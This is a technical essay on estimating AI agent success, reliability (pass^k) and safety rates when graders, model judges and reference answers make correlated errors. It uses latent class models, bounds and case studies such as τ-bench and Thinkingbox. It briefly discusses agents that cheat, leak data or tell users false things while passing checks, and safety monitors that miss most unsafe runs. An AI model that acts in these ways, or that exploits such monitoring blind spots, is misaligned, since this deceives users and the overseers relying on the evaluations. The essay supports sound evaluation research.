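With the model judge added as a third grader, one population is enough to estimate everything. The three graders' verdicts on the 1,000 runs form eight patterns. The last column is calculated from the fitted model.

| Gold match | Reviewer | Judge | Runs | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | 218 | 99% |
| pass | pass | fail | 60 | 90% |
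| pass | fail | pass | 32 | 75% |
| pass | fail | fail | 30 | 20% |
| fail | pass | pass | 234 | 92% |
| fail | pass | fail | 108 | 50% |
| fail | fail | pass | 96 | 25% |
| fail | fail | fail | 222 | 3% |

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas for this case, and Ameur and colleagues apply the same relations to model judges. Let c₁₂ be the excess agreement of graders 1 and 2. Let T be the three-way version, the average product of the graders' deviations from their own pass rates, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the graders err independently,

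c₁₂ = p(1 − p)·J₁·J₂

T = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)·J₁·J₂·J₃.

The excess agreement is 0.0672 for the gold match and reviewer, 0.0528 for the gold match and judge, and 0.0924 for the reviewer and judge. T is −0.0074. Dividing T² by the product of the three pairwise values cancels every J and leaves

(1 − 2p)² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = 1/6,

so p is 40% or 60%. T is negative, which means that p is above one half if all three graders are better than chance. The gold match's J then follows from its agreement with the other two:

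J² = (0.0672 × 0.0528) ÷ (0.0924 × 0.24) = 0.16.

J is 0.4, and the sensitivity is the pass rate plus (1 − p)J, or 0.34 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 50%.

The error rates make intuitive sense. The gold match agrees with the reviewer and the judge less than they agree with each other, so its estimated J is the lowest. The success rate is harder to explain because it depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise ones. Pepe and Janes say they have no intuitive explanation for this.

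It also makes the estimate imprecise, because T is so small that sampling noise can easily obscure it. With 1,000 runs, the 95% margin around the 60% is about ±8 points even if every assumption holds. Perfect labels on a random sample of about 130 runs would give the same precision.

In 1979, a year before Hui and Walter, Dawid and Skene, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had published a version for any number of raters and categories. They were dealing with patient records in which observers made mistakes. Applied to the three graders, their method works like this:

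1. Guess which runs succeeded, for instance by majority vote.
2. Work out each grader's error rates as if the guesses were true.
3. Use those rates to calculate each run's probability of success.
4. Recalculate the error rates, counting a run with a 92% chance of success as 0.92 of a success and 0.08 of a failure. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The final probabilities are in the table. They add up to 600 successes, whereas a majority vote passes only 544 runs. Researchers who combine labels from crowd workers or model judges still use this method, and most versions keep its assumption of independent errors.

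### When graders share mistakes

Suppose that a confident closing message can mislead both the reviewer and the judge. They wrongly pass the same 60 failed runs, instead of the 20 that independent mistakes would produce. Each grader's own error rates stay the same, and so does the true success rate of 60%. The three-grader formulas now give:

| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 68% |
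| Reviewer's specificity | 80% | 98% |
| Judge's specificity | 75% | 89% |
| Gold match's sensitivity | 50% | 45% |

The model can account for agreement only as both graders being right, so it counts most of the shared false passes as successes and the gold match's rejections of them as errors. The model again fits the data perfectly. As Pepe and Janes point out, data from three tests can't show whether the independence assumption holds.

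One dataset, with results from three hearing tests on 666 subjects, also included the subjects' true hearing status. The latent class model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42%, and overstated the tests' accuracy. The classification rule derived from the model, which treated anyone with two or more positive results as impaired, wrongly flagged 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

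Model judges share many mistakes. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

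The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one. The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent errors, even when they had access to the correct answers.

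These were short language questions, not agent runs. Kohli defines the correct answer as the majority of the 100 human labels, so some of the shared errors may be on items where the human majority is debatable. Still, the pattern held in two other language datasets and in a task of choosing the better of two answers, with 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes.

Judges from different companies still tend to make errors on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The strongest models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of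 independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although the first three models still had the most accurate majority vote.

Asking one model repeatedly is worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2026), seven open-weight models judged each of 250 answers ten times under three kinds of prompt. On the balanced part of the data, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 settings, a latent class model that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error, and its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate missed the value from human labels. Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. This brought coverage up to 90% on the balanced data, but the extended model needs at least five ratings per item instead of three.

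Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of agent runs in AgentRewardBench that found substantial dependence between judges, with values from 0.41 to 0.70, even among runs of similar length with the same true result.

A gold-trajectory match compares the agent's calls with the recorded ones and ignores its prose, so a persuasive message can't affect the result. This makes the match more promising to pair with a model judge than a second model judge would be, though an unclear task could still cause both to err. The match pairs badly with an end-state check, because an agent that makes exactly the recorded calls normally reaches the recorded end state, so a run that wrongly passes the match tends to wrongly pass the check too. In τ-bench, a mistake in the recorded actions would also lead both graders to reject the same good runs.

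None of these studies fits a latent class model that includes a gold-trajectory match as a grader. Ameur and colleagues come closest, with theory and simulations for three model judges. AgentRewardBench would allow a partial test, because it has a rule-based grader, several model judges and expert labels to check the estimates against.

### Modelling the dependence

A latent class model can account for mistakes that graders share if there are enough graders to estimate the extra parameters. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, did this for five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The usual reference test is to grow the bacteria from a stool sample, but they often die on the way to the laboratory. Three of the newer tests use antibodies to detect the bacteria's proteins, so they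 might make the same mistakes.

The researchers fitted three models to 623 samples. The model with independent errors predicted that 34 samples would be positive on all five tests, but there were 41. It failed all of the goodness-of-fit checks, as did a model in which all five tests shared a source of error. A model in which only the three antibody tests shared errors predicted 40 such samples and narrowly passed. Under this model, culture detects an estimated 82% of infections (95% interval 70% to 90%), and an estimated 10.5% of patients were infected, compared with 9.0% by culture alone. The researchers warn in a conference abstract about the same data, published in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, that different assumptions about dependence can give inconsistent accuracy estimates.

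Goodness-of-fit checks won't always identify the right model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias every estimate, and that with few tests, several forms may fit the data about equally well. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of schistosomiasis studies, two common forms are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Even the best campylobacter model left unexplained dependence between two pairs of tests. It was credible because the biology gave a reason to expect shared errors among those three tests in particular. The equivalent for agents would be knowing which judges use the same underlying model or read the same evidence.

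It is sometimes fair to assume that graders' errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares laboratory methods for reading one gene, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Errors may also be independent among similar runs even if they are correlated overall. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) assumes independence only among items with the same observed features, such as a text's difficulty. Its method can handle a shared weakness on long texts if length is one of those features, and it can test the assumption when there are more than three graders. A shared weakness that the recorded features don't capture would still bias the result.

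A few trusted labels help more than a better guess about the dependence. In a later paper by Albert and Dodd, as summarized by the NIH, the US medical research agency, a small share of cases also received a gold-standard test. The estimates of the tests' error rates then barely changed with the form of dependence the model assumed.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without such labels, evaluators can report a range. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every success rate from 0% to 100%. Assuming that good runs get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't narrow that range, because it still allows judges that can't tell good runs from bad ones.

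Minimum error rates do narrow it. If a grader passes a share q of runs, its sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, then

(q + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ p ≤ q ÷ a.

The reviewer passes 62% of the runs. If earlier labelled runs show a sensitivity of at least 80% and a specificity of at least 70%, the true success rate is between 46% and 78%. This range is wide, but it holds however many mistakes the reviewer shares with the judge. The minimums must also hold for the agents being scored, and error rates measured on earlier runs may not apply to them.

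With several judges, it helps to record which ones passed each run. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer estimated the share of toxic texts from three models' verdicts. Their estimated range was about half as wide when they used each model's own verdicts and minimum accuracy as when they used only the number of votes.

Researchers can also bound the accuracy of a detector they have tested against an imperfect reference, but the bounds can be too wide to show that a seemingly accurate detector is useful. An influential early COVID-19 study reported that chest CT scans had a sensitivity of 96.5% measured against PCR tests. In *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*, Obradović and Ziegler (2026) allowed for errors in the PCR results and could not rule out that a scan, whatever it showed, would leave a doctor less certain than before about whether the patient was infected.

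A sensitivity analysis shows how the estimate changes with the assumed amount of dependence. In the example with 60 shared false passes, assuming no dependence gives a success rate of 68%, and assuming the right amount gives 60%. An evaluator who doesn't know the right amount should report both. Ameur and colleagues run a similar analysis on a simulation with a true rate of 52.5%, where assuming independence gives 50.2%. Allowing dependence up to the level they built into the simulation gives a range of 41% to 60%, and allowing up to half that level gives 46% to 55%. They stress that this limit can't be estimated from the same three judges' verdicts and has to come from human labels or a range fixed in advance. As dependence increased in their simulations, the label-free method's average error grew from about 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the error from a random human audit of 10% of the runs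 stayed at or below one point.

### Consistency checks

Logic alone can also rule out some claims about graders, with no assumption about how their errors are related. If two graders disagree about a run, they can't both be perfect. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this idea from perfection to any minimum standard. When a grader sorts ten items into two classes, there are 286 possible combinations of the true class sizes and the number of correct verdicts in each class. If we know the grader put four items in one class and six in the other, only 35 remain possible.

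The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 runs. Suppose an evaluator requires every grader to have sensitivity and specificity of at least 75%. The gold match passes only 340 runs, so it can reach 75% sensitivity only if at most 453 runs succeeded. The reviewer fails only 380 runs, so it can reach 75% specificity only if at most 506 runs failed, which means at least 494 succeeded. Both can't be true, so at least one grader is below the standard. The highest standard that both could meet is about 72%.

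Corrada-Emmanuel uses this as an alarm for model judges. In one test, GPT-4 and the researchers who created the MT-Bench benchmark each compared 25 pairs of answers, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. Whatever the correct choices were, at least one grader must have scored about 46% or less on at least one of the three options.

The alarm doesn't show which grader is at fault. In the example, it is the gold match, whose sensitivity is 50%, but the pass counts alone are also consistent with the reviewer being at fault. The alarm can also fail to go off when both graders are bad. If they make all the same mistakes, they never disagree, and their verdicts are consistent with both being perfect.

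## What reference errors do to measured reliability

An airline that lets an agent cancel bookings needs it to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Reliability here means repeated success on the same task. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k runs, which τ-bench introduced. According to Sierra, early agents built on models such as GPT-4 completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks, and only about 25% when they had to complete the same task eight times.

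Average success, or pass@1, is the share of single runs that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer who can try several patches and keep the one that works, but it doesn't help a customer whose booking the agent has already cancelled by mistake. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), the gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that an agent can produce but doesn't produce consistently.

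To estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes, evaluators calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = (c choose k) ÷ (n choose k).

They then average this over the tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula is valid only if earlier runs don't affect later ones. If nobody resets the database, the second run of a cancellation task starts with the booking already cancelled.

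### Errors fixed to a task and errors that vary by run

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of its runs on every task, and its runs are independent. Its true pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. One benchmark has wrong references for 10% of its tasks and rejects every valid run on those tasks. A second benchmark has correct references, but its grader rejects 10% of valid runs at random. Neither benchmark passes a bad run.

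| | One run | All of 8 runs | At least one of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 95% | 66% | 100% |
| 10% of tasks always reject | 85.5% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% of valid runs rejected at random | 85.5% | 29% | 100% |

The single-run scores are identical, but on the second benchmark the agent looks less than half as reliable as on the first.

Both results follow from applying the misclassification formula to each task separately. Let θ be the agent's true success rate on a task, and let Se be the grader's sensitivity on that task. If there are no false passes, a run passes with probability Se·θ, and all k runs pass with probability (Se·θ)^k. The measured pass^k is the average of this probability over the tasks.

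In the first benchmark, Se is 0 for a share b of the tasks and 1 for the rest. If the broken tasks are as difficult as the others,

measured pass^k = (1 − b) × true pass^k.

In the second, Se is 1 − r on every task, where r is the share of valid runs that the grader rejects, so

measured pass^k = (1 − r)^k × true pass^k.

Broken references lower the agent's score by the same proportion however many runs it makes, but random rejections lower it further with each added run, because any successful run may be rejected. Over 20 runs, the agent's true rate of succeeding every time is 36%. The benchmark with broken references would report 32%, and the one with random rejections would report 4%.

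*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, measures robustness by dividing pass^k by pass@1. The effect of references that always reject valid runs cancels out in this ratio. In the example, the true ratio is 0.70, and the first benchmark also gives 0.70, but the second gives 0.33. A paired comparison can also avoid this effect. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that an agent solves in every run under one setting but not the other. A task whose reference always rejects valid runs is therefore never counted.

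Random errors are easier to reduce than fixed ones if they come from a judge whose verdicts on the same run vary. *AssetOpsBench* (2025) has its judge grade each run five times and averages the results. If a judge accepts a valid run 90% of the time and its five verdicts are independent, a majority vote accepts it 99.1% of the time, and the measured pass^8 in the example rises from 29% to 62%. Voting doesn't help when the judge would reject a valid run every time.

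Evaluators could also divide the measured pass^k by (1 − r)^k, but this requires knowing r very accurately. For the measured 29%, an r of 10% gives the correct 66%, while an r of 8% gives 56%.

### Agents that vary their path

A reference that records only one valid path can produce either kind of error, depending on the agent. Suppose two agents both succeed in 95% of their runs, and 90% of each agent's successes follow the recorded path. The first agent takes the same path every time it repeats a task, and that path matches the recorded one on 90% of tasks. Its measured pass^8 is 60%. The second agent picks a new path in each run, with a 90% chance of picking the recorded one on every task. Its measured pass^8 is 29%, although the two agents are equally reliable.

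The bias is large enough to reverse a ranking. If the agent with fixed habits succeeded in only 90% of its runs, its true pass^8 would be 43%, below the other agent's 66%. But its measured pass^8 would be 39%, and it would still appear to be the more reliable agent.

Real agents vary their paths from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models five times on each task of τ-bench and of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agents chose similar types of action each time but were much less consistent about the order, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling wherever possible.

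Much of this variation is probably harmless. *SABER* (2025) found that in τ-bench runs, each additional deviation in an action that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks, while deviations in other actions had little or no effect. A grader that requires look-ups in one order would therefore mark agents as unreliable for differences that customers wouldn't notice.

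### When a wrong agent looks reliable

Random false passes have little effect on pass^k, because an agent would have to get lucky in every run, but false passes that recur every time a task is run can raise it considerably.

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 60% of the tasks and always makes the same mistake on the other 40%. If the grader randomly passes one failed run in ten, the single-run score rises to 64%, but pass^8 stays at about 60%. If the checks for a quarter of the failed tasks miss the mistake, both scores are 70% no matter how often the agent runs. The random errors raise pass@8 more than the faulty checks do, from 60% to 83%, because the agent needs only one false pass on a task.

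The agent that does nothing is the extreme case. It passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, and since it does the same thing every time, its pass^k is 38% for every k. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent on the original τ-bench leaderboard, has a pass^k of 46% for one run, 33% for two and 22.5% for four. By this measure, the do-nothing agent is more reliable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when k is two or more.

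Coding tests can have the same effect. METR (2025) found that, in agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large software projects, working code often wasn't usable as it stood because of problems such as poor test coverage or formatting. If the target condition is code that a maintainer could accept, an agent that always writes working code with such problems gets a false pass every time.

Some reliability measures reward consistent failure on purpose. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* wants to separate reliability from ability, so it defines outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

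(2 × success rate − 1)².

Consistency is 1 for a task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one on which it succeeds half the time. A reference that rejects every valid run therefore makes an agent look perfectly consistent on that task. With many runs, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on each task has a true consistency of 0.81. A benchmark in which 10% of the references reject every valid run would report 0.83, slightly too high, and one that randomly rejects 10% of valid runs would report 0.50.

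This may explain the results when the same researchers compared all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with the 26 in which an earlier audit had found no errors. Accuracy was higher on the 26 tasks, and so was predictability, which measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which is what we would expect if agents had been marked wrong every time on many of the removed tasks.

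### Thinkingbox: 507 workflows, 20 runs each

The largest set of repeated runs comes from Thinkingbox, a Microsoft test environment. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and requests for computer access. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records. The agent talks to a simulated user and passes only if the final database matches the expected one exactly. In 30 tasks, a model judge also checks whether the agent told the user a required piece of information.

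| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed every attempt on more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 passed at least one attempt on 94% of the tasks, compared with 71% for Astra.

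Published figures for the same results differ because they are calculated in two ways. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25% by strict count, the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs. The paper gives 30.62% because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 passes counts as 0.95²⁰, or 36% of a success, instead of zero. The paper uses this method to distinguish between weak models on difficult tasks, and acknowledges that it is biased. But the paper's figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the strict count, so comparing the two models' published values exaggerates the difference between them. The table uses only strict counts.

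GPT-5.4's average pass rate is 40 points higher than the share of tasks it passes in all 20 runs. References that reject every valid run can't explain this gap. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so there can be at most 31 such references, unless some of its passes were false. Without those 31 tasks, GPT-5.4 would average 69.6% and pass 26.9% of tasks in all 20 runs, and the gap would grow to 43 points.

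Random rejections could explain much more, and the results themselves limit how common they can be. If a grader randomly rejects a share r of valid runs, dividing one formula by the other gives

measured pass^k ÷ measured pass@1 = (1 − r)^(k−1) × true pass^k ÷ true pass@1.

If a grader rejects a fraction r of valid runs at random, the measured ratio of success in all k runs to success in one is at most (1 − r)^(k−1), because an agent can't succeed in all k runs more often than it succeeds in one. This limit is loose for a short series of runs. In *IDA-Bench* (2025), a data-analysis benchmark, DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell from 25% in one run to 5% in all three. Random rejections could account for the whole drop only if the grader rejected 55% of valid runs, which seems unlikely.

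Over 20 runs, even a small rate of grading errors can greatly reduce the share of tasks an agent passes every time. For GPT-5.4, the ratio of that share to its average pass rate is 0.39. A grader that randomly rejected just 4.9% of valid runs could in principle account for the entire drop. But the same grader scored GPT-6 Astra, whose ratio of 0.78 allows for a rejection rate of at most 1.3%. Correcting for that rate would raise the share of tasks GPT-5.4 passes every time from 25% to about 33%, still only half of its average. So if random rejections affect all agents and tasks equally, most of the drop is real.

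Reference errors may not affect all models equally. Each task has one expected final database. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes and inspected the rest by hand, but an exact comparison with the expected database could still fail a run over a harmless difference, and one model may produce such differences more often than another. Experts could check for this by reading failed runs from the tasks that GPT-5.4 passes only some of the time.

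The simulated user may also cause failures that are weak evidence about the agent. It is played by GPT-5.4-mini, whose wording varies from run to run. Li and colleagues had two other models check 19,390 of its replies for claims supported by neither its instructions nor the conversation. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged replies and confirmed only about half of the flags. They also reviewed 60 unflagged replies and agreed with the models on all of them.

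In 1,000 conversations with each agent, GPT-5.4 received about 53 flagged replies and Claude Opus 5 received nine. If half of the flags were correct and each faulty reply ruined a different, randomly chosen run, GPT-5.4's true all-20 rate would be about 43% and Opus 5's about 52%, reducing the gap from 22 points to nine. This is close to a worst case, because many faulty replies are probably harmless and some would occur in runs that failed anyway. Still, it suggests that the difference in reliability between these two models is less certain than the 20 runs per task imply.

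Thinkingbox can also make agents look too reliable. In the 477 tasks without a model judge, an agent that updates the records correctly but tells the user something false still passes, and it can do so 20 times in a row. A weaker grader that checked only whether a run ended cleanly after at least one change to the records, with no error in the last tool response, would pass 67% of 79,853 failed runs.

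### Repeated runs as a diagnostic

Repeated runs can help to tell a broken task from a weak agent, since the two often leave different patterns.

Tasks that strong agents never pass are the obvious place to look for wrong references, though some of them may just be hard. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks have broken references and another 10% are too hard for every current agent, only a third of the never-passed tasks have broken references. The heat map on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page makes never-passed tasks easy to find by showing how often each agent solved each task across reruns.

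A list of tasks that were never passed is useful only if it draws on several agents. GPT-6 Astra failed every run on 147 Thinkingbox tasks, but Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of those in one or more runs. A single pass doesn't show that a task's reference answer is correct. If a grader passes 1% of failed runs at random, an agent that always fails has an 18% chance of at least one pass in 20 runs.

Comparing the final states of the failed runs narrows the list further. As in the MMLU audit, a result that different agents agree on but the grader rejects is a good candidate for an expert to check. When one agent never passes a task that others usually pass, the cause may be a real weakness or a valid habit that the grader doesn't accept. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends splitting the variance in scores into components to see whether an apparent difference between agents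 comes from how particular agents fare on particular tasks.

Two dummy agents can test the grader. One submits the reference solution and should always pass, and the other does nothing and should always fail. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made sure that every reference solution in *DMAIC-Bench*, a benchmark of industrial data analysis, scores 1.000 and that the do-nothing agent scores 0.000. τ-bench's airline tasks would have failed the do-nothing check. Peng and colleagues note that these scores can't reveal a rule that both the reference solution and the scoring program apply wrongly, so they also had experts confirm the labels.

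Tasks with mixed results are harder to interpret, because either the agent or the grader may have changed. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* compares two identical runs of the model Qwen3.7 Max on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The scores were 70.6% and 72.8%, but 53 verdicts changed, 21 from pass to fail and 32 from fail to pass. LayerLens, which sells evaluation tools, acknowledges that timeouts or unstable tests may have caused some of these changes, and that it can't tell from its records which ones came from changes in the model's work.

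The two runs do show that most of the variation is between tasks. The model passed 66.4% of the tasks both times, but it would have passed only 51.4% both times if every task had the same 71.7% chance of success. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k can't be lower than the average success rate raised to the power k when runs share hidden conditions such as task difficulty, and treats a large gap between the two as a reason to investigate. Broken references widen this gap in the same way as differences in difficulty, so its size doesn't identify the cause.

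Regrading saved work can separate the grader's variation from the agent's. If LayerLens ran the tests again on the same patches, any change in a verdict would be due to the tests or the computers running them.

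## What reference errors do to measured safety

In a safety evaluation, the target condition is an unsafe run, such as one where the agent leaked a password, deleted another team's files or cheated. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe runs that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe runs that it doesn't flag. The earlier formulas still hold, but unsafe runs are usually rare, so a grader that measures success fairly well can measure safety very badly.

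### Mostly false alarms

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs, 1% of them are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| | Really unsafe | Really safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The grader flags 5.9% of runs as unsafe, almost six times the true rate of 1%, and only 15% of the runs it flags are actually unsafe. It would still flag 5% of runs from an agent that never did anything unsafe, and 6.7% from an agent with a true rate of 2%. Evaluators would need about 12,800 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 1% and 2%, compared with about 2,300 with a perfect grader.

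The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate of 1%, but only if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right. If evaluators assume 0.95, the corrected rate is 2.2% when the real value is 0.94 and slightly below zero when it is 0.96. A ten-point error in the assumed sensitivity changes the corrected rate by only about 0.1 points. Estimating a specificity of 0.95 to within half a point requires roughly 7,300 labelled safe runs.

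Having experts read the alarms takes less work. If they read all 585 and make no mistakes, they confirm 90 and report a rate of 0.9%. Rechecking only the alarms works well here because nearly all of the grader's mistakes are false alarms, though rechecking only one kind of verdict can make a success rate less accurate. The confirmed rate equals the true rate times the grader's sensitivity, so it can't exceed the true rate.

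Evaluators can't easily tell how far the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is below the true rate, because the ten unsafe runs the grader missed are among 9,415 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged runs would contain none of the ten about 72% of the time. Evaluators can also plant unsafe behaviour in some runs and count how often the grader finds it, but planted behaviour may be easier to spot than what agents do on their own.

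### When nothing is flagged

Suppose the grader flags none of n independent runs. Let u be the true share of unsafe runs and s the grader's sensitivity. Each run sets off an alarm with a probability of at least s·u, so the chance of no alarms at all is at most

(1 − s·u)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n·s·u).

This falls to 5% when n·s·u is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate:

u ≤ 3 ÷ (n·s).

With a perfect grader, 300 runs without an alarm show that at most 1% of runs are unsafe. If the grader catches only 20% of unsafe runs (a sensitivity of 0.2), the same 300 runs show only that at most 5% are unsafe, and lowering that bound to 1% would take 1,500 runs without an alarm.

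False alarms don't invalidate the bound, because they only make it less likely that no alarms occur. But s has to describe this agent's unsafe runs, and if s might be zero, no number of runs gives a bound.

### A quality gate that caught one defect in five

A sensitivity of 0.2 is realistic for at least one working system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations, had people read the full transcripts and tool calls, and compared these readers' findings with the results of the system's automatic quality gate. Some of the defects concern safety. In one test, a customer with dairy products in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway.

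In one batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems (22%, 95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, it flagged nothing, though human reviewers found 23 defects. The pooled figure is about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide because different things were counted in each batch.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can't fix the second batch's result. That batch had no alarms, so the numerator is specificity minus one, and the corrected defect rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. For a gate that flags 10% of conversations, sensitivities of 0.18 to 0.22 and specificities of 0.95 to 1 would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues offer this range only as an illustration, because they never measured specificity and they measured sensitivity on recurring problems rather than conversations.

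If the sensitivity had been 20%, the absence of alarms in 100 conversations would have implied a defect rate of at most 15%. But the sensitivity to most of these defects was probably zero. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't answer or violates a hard-coded check. A model judge also scores each conversation, but its scores don't affect the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no better category. The gate passed all 220 conversations. A better judge would not have changed this, so evaluators need to measure the sensitivity of the whole system, not just the judge's.

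The human reviewers missed defects too. Two annotators independently read 80 conversations. One flagged 15 and the other nine, with eight in common, and seven of the eight disagreements turned out to be real defects that one of them had overlooked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that errors in the human labels can only make the gate look better than it is. Missed defects do have that effect, but false alarms can make it look worse, and in a third batch a second reviewer confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected issues, or 58%. Even if only the same share of the 23 defects in the second batch were real, the gate still missed all of those roughly 13 defects.

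### Testing a detector against faulty labels

When unsafe runs are rare, a few wrong human labels can make an excellent safety detector look poor.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 runs (2%) are unsafe. The labellers recognize all 200 but also mislabel 196 (2%) of the 9,800 safe runs as unsafe, for a total of 396 "unsafe" labels. A perfect detector flags only the 200 unsafe runs, so its measured sensitivity is 200/396, or 51%.

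The general formula has two groups of runs in the numerator: unsafe runs that both the labels and the detector get right, and safe runs that both get wrong. Let Se and Sp be the detector's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se(L) and Sp(L) those of the labels. If their errors are independent,

apparent sensitivity = [ u·Se(L)·Se + (1 − u)(1 − Sp(L))(1 − Sp) ] ÷ [ u·Se(L) + (1 − u)(1 − Sp(L)) ].

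The same perfect detector and the same labellers give very different results as unsafe runs become rarer:

| Runs that are really unsafe | Runs labelled unsafe | Detector's apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 2,160 | 93% |
| 200 (2%) | 396 | 51% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 220 | 9% |

Labels that miss unsafe runs mainly affect precision. If the labellers overlook 40 of the 200 unsafe runs and mislabel no safe ones, the perfect detector has a measured sensitivity of 100% and a measured specificity of 99.6%. But 40 of its 200 alarms count as false, so its precision appears to be only 80%.

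A detector can also score higher by making the same mistakes as the labellers, just as an agent can by repeating a reference answer's errors. A detector that flagged exactly the 396 runs labelled unsafe would get a perfect score, although almost half of its alarms would be false. Developers risk this if the same people or the same model label both the detector's training data and its test data.

### The Gart–Buck and Staquet corrections

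If the labels' own error rates are known, a formula can remove their effect. Gart and Buck published one in 1966 and Staquet and colleagues another in 1981. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, show that the two are equivalent. Let N be the number of runs, L the number labelled unsafe, D the number the detector flags, and A the number that are both. Then

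corrected sensitivity = [ A − D(1 − Sp(L)) ] ÷ [ L − N(1 − Sp(L)) ].

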